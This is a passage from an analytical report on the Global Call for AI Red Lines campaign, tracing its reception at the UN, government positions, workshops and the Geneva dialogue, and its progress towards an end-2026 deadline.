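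One early news story, *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), called the UN "the perfect place for a very nonspecific declaration". It also listed Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, but only individual employees of those companies had signed. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported this correctly and noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed.

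The call was a background detail in some reports on the UN meetings. Value the Markets' *AI's double-edged sword* mentioned it alongside two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Isabella Wilkinson of the London think tank Chatham House called these bodies "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless". Her prediction was bad news for the campaign, whose organisers hoped both bodies would help define the red lines.

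Segerie was pleased with the coverage. He summed up its message as Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation, and thought this was "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". The signed text set a far higher standard. He also doubted how much publicity can do by itself, writing in another comment that surveys already showed many people were against AI and that nothing seemed to be happening as a result. This is hard to reconcile with CeSIA's argument that public concern influences policymakers.

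### One sentence at the Security Council

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, chaired a debate on AI and international security on 24 September. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows that Bengio spoke mainly about concentrated power, malicious use and loss of control. He asked for more research on safe AI and for technology to let countries verify each other's compliance with agreements.

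Bengio mentioned the call in one sentence, telling members that 200 experts, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, supported international red lines. He did not give an example of a red line or mention the deadline at the end of 2026. He then turned to transparency, which he called the most important way to increase public protection.

Bengio's mention of the call seems to have drawn little attention. The UN's press summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, covers his speech in two paragraphs but leaves out the call. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), a report on the week's meetings for readers interested in arms control, also omits it.

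Segerie nevertheless wrote that the principle of red lines had never come up so openly at such a high diplomatic level. He said that Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the session with "a firm call to action for red lines". Guterres did ask for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, with a binding treaty by 2026, but neither he nor any of the 15 Council members used the phrase "red lines" or mentioned the campaign.

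### What Council members wanted to ban

Segerie claimed that, in the debate, almost all Council members favoured "AI regulation or setting red lines" and almost all countries supported at least some red lines. The table sorts the members by what their representatives said.

| Position | Council members |
|---|---|
| Humans must keep control over the use of force or weapons | Algeria, China, Denmark, France, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone |
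| International rules, standards or safeguards, but no specific ban | Greece, Guyana, Slovenia, Somalia, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Objections to the international approach under discussion | Russia, United States |

Some of these placements are debatable. Greece, for example, wanted human oversight of military AI but did not propose to ban systems without it.

Segerie's first claim is correct, mainly because it counts support for any kind of regulation. The second is too strong, because only seven of the 15 members named something close to a red line, and all seven were talking about military force. France agreed with Guterres that no autonomous weapon should make a life-or-death decision without human control. Sierra Leone went furthest, asking for an outright ban on using tools that include generative AI against civilians and civilian infrastructure.

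No member proposed a ban on AI that copies itself, that people cannot shut down, or that helps users make weapons of mass destruction. China came closest when it said that keeping AI under human control was essential. That principle could cover advanced models as well as weapons, but China did not propose a threshold or a way to check compliance. Panama wanted an international framework for developing and deploying AI, with independent audits, and complained that private developers were escaping public scrutiny. Its proposal resembles the oversight CeSIA wants, but without prohibitions.

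Other members shared the campaign's worries without adopting its solution. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, warned that superintelligence was on the horizon and that malign actors could get access to new chemical and biological weapons. His answer was "resilience", meaning that societies should learn to use AI and adopt it safely. Russia compared the AI race to an arms race and said it could threaten humanity's future.

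Support for limits on autonomous weapons is weak evidence of support for limits on AI models. A government could easily accept a weapons ban, which restricts what armed forces do, but refuse a ban on dangerous AI behaviours because it restricts what companies may build. This is especially true of a government that has large AI companies and wants them to stay ahead.

Russia's representative objected to rules that divide AI applications into good and bad, because he expected a small group of mostly Western countries to decide which uses were responsible. His complaint was about Western summits on military AI, but it also applies to red lines, since someone has to decide what is forbidden. Russia also said the Security Council was the wrong place for the discussion and preferred UN bodies in which every country takes part. The organisers were already planning to use such bodies, so this objection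 did not rule out their approach.

### The American position

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, represented the United States. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he told the Council. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among ideological fixations that he considered dangers to progress.

Segerie argued that this did not amount to rejecting all international norms. He pointed out that President Trump had told the General Assembly the United States would develop an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. Trump had also hoped the UN could play "a constructive role".

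The distinction is reasonable, since the United States had already agreed with China that humans should control nuclear weapons. But it does little to help the campaign. Trump wanted to use AI to enforce an existing ban on weapons, which would put no limits on AI itself. The organisers want a treaty and an international inspection body, which is very close to what Kratsios rejected.

American policy in 2026 moved in a similar direction. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary system in which companies give the government early access to advanced models. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences, which the campaign's FAQ recommends. Later that month, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring economic growth through AI. The Trump administration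 was therefore willing to sign international agreements on AI, but for a different purpose from the campaign's.

The administration also opposed limits that came from a company. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million defence contract. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to uphold the same limits. Tanner and colleagues report that in June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how it uses their products. The dispute involved no international body, so it weakens Segerie's argument that the United States objected mainly to centralised governance.

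Transformer had predicted this difficulty at the launch. It called the statement a meaningful step towards international consensus but said it was unlikely to change governance in practice, "largely due to American opposition". It quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, which criticised many international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or for being influenced by Chinese companies.

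### Six workshops and a UNESCO subgroup

After the launch, the campaign turned to finding red lines that people could agree on. The organisers held six workshops in five countries in six months:

- New York, around the General Assembly, in October 2025
- London, at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law
- Singapore, at AAAI, a large scientific conference on AI
- Delhi, during the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026
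- Paris, at an AI safety conference hosted by UNESCO
- Paris, at a G7-labelled conference at the university Sciences Po.

The organisers say they have dealt with diplomats from more than 20 countries. The London session is the best documented. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that 76 experts from 16 countries met there behind closed doors. They included people from governments, national AI safety institutes, leading AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO.

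According to the campaign's website, the same six areas of risk, from biological weapons to children's safety, "surfaced independently" at every workshop. This overstates the workshops' independence, because the campaign convened all of them, and The Future Society writes that insights from an earlier meeting directly informed the London session. Agreement across the workshops can help diplomats choose subjects for negotiation, but it does not show that their governments would accept a ban.

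The second meeting of AI Safety Connect also included a panel on red lines, according to Communications of the ACM. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded this series of events, and both he and AI Safety Connect signed the call. The audience was probably already sympathetic.

UNESCO recognised the subject more formally by making red lines the theme of a subgroup in its network of civil society organisations and academics. The subgroup has held discussions in several countries and studied earlier proposals for governing unacceptable risks. Its members can draft proposals but cannot bind UNESCO's member states.

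The website also lists political leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, but the list is unreliable. It includes Pope Francis in an answer about what has happened since the launch, although he died in April 2025, five months before the campaign began. It also names US Vice President JD Vance, whose support for binding international rules would be a major departure from what Kratsios told the Security Council.

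### Guterres's red lines in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers of the call had hoped the dialogue would consult scientists, companies and civil society, and then publish clear and verifiable red lines.

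Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, but the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* shows that he meant something narrower than the campaign did. He said that AI must never take away people's dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the important decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He did not mention self-replication or what to do about AI systems that escape human control.

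Guterres's priority on safety was closer to CeSIA's work. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. These could eventually become the shared thresholds in the signed text, although he did not propose banning systems that exceed them.

Human rights groups in Geneva used "red lines" much as Guterres did. Global Partners Digital (2026) argued that red lines apply the logic of existing human rights law to AI. Its examples included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate people. The UN human rights office joined civil society groups for a consultation on how to put red lines into practice. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants stressed that the people affected by AI must help decide where to draw the lines.

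Five civil society coalitions went further and asked the chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria in their summary. Their list, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), includes AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but not self-replication or general loss of control. The coalitions cited a 2024 General Assembly resolution as a basis for their request, so at least one of their reasons predated the call, even if the campaign helped popularize the phrase.

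This helps the campaign if it wants as many allies as possible, but it also lets a government say it supports red lines while thinking only of surveillance or discrimination. Habryka had worried about this kind of hidden disagreement among the signatories, and in Geneva the disagreement extended to the Secretary-General.

The chairs did not include the coalitions' proposal for red lines among the points of agreement. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short account by the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas where they saw views converging: AI's promise for development, unequal access to it, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation.

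Governments' priorities help explain why. Before the meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A delegation whose country has little access to advanced AI may see little point in using its influence to ban dangerous versions of it.

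### The organisers' plan and its results

The organisers had published five possible steps towards an agreement and presented them as complementary, so the failure of one would not have ended the campaign. The table compares each step with what happened.

| Proposed step | Result |
|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS, perhaps starting with members of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI | The G7 leaders' texts from June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima process |
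| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | The panel's first report made no policy recommendations, and none of its three planned briefs is specifically about red lines |
| Countries endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 | The campaign held a workshop there but does not report any endorsement |
| The Geneva dialogue produces a document defining red lines | The chairs' four areas of agreement did not include them |
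| By the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement opens the way to treaty negotiations | In late November, Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks |

The scientific panel looked like the campaign's best opportunity, because its co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, had presented the call at the UN. They deliberately made no recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's assessment of evidence. That was probably sensible for a new body that needs the trust of governments with opposing views. The panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of different governance instruments, the last of which could still discuss red lines.

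The best technical progress may have come from specialists outside the AI debate. In March 2026, according to the campaign's website, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of ways people might misuse AI. Its staff know which kinds of help would matter to someone making a chemical weapon, so their list could make at least one of the FAQ's examples more precise.

The campaign had also named the September 2026 General Assembly as an opportunity for diplomacy. Guterres's appeal two months later suggests that diplomats did not agree on a framework for red lines there.

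### Trump, Xi and autonomous weapons

Two developments in November 2026 came closer to what the signatories wanted. The first was a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither country included this agreement in a written statement after the talks.

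The United States and China had already made a more practical arrangement. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help prevent misunderstandings after an AI-related accident or attack, but it does not prohibit anything.

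Second, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

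This is the clearest movement towards one of the FAQ's ten examples. It also fits the Security Council debate, where members were far more willing to name limits on weapons than on AI models. But even if the experts finish on time, in late 2028, it will be well after the date Guterres set for a binding treaty.

There is no public evidence that the call contributed to either development. The discussions on autonomous weapons began more than a decade before the campaign. The two presidents had other reasons to talk about AI, including competition between their countries and the serious incidents of 2026. On its website in mid-2026, the campaign cited an earlier conversation between Trump and Xi about guardrails as an encouraging sign but did not claim credit for it.

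### What is left of the deadline

As of 5 December 2026, governments have less than four weeks to meet the signatories' deadline. They cannot realistically put red lines into operation by then, since they have not agreed on what to prohibit or who would enforce the prohibitions. A resolution or ministerial statement that only opened negotiations would be easier, but would normally take weeks of diplomacy to prepare. France, which holds the G7 presidency until 31 December, would be an obvious country to lead such an effort, but the three AI safety priorities that Open Magazine reported from Macron's November meeting did not include red lines.

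Transformer's forecast has therefore proved correct so far, though American opposition only partly explains why. Governments at the Geneva dialogue cared more about access to AI, the scientific panel chose not to give policy advice, and Russia distrusted rules written by small groups of countries. A friendlier American government would have helped, but the organisers would still have had to persuade other countries to prioritise red lines.

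The next session of the Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. According to Tanner and colleagues, it is the last one the General Assembly has authorised so far. The UN will have a new Secretary-General by then, so the campaign will need to win over Guterres's successor as well as the member states.
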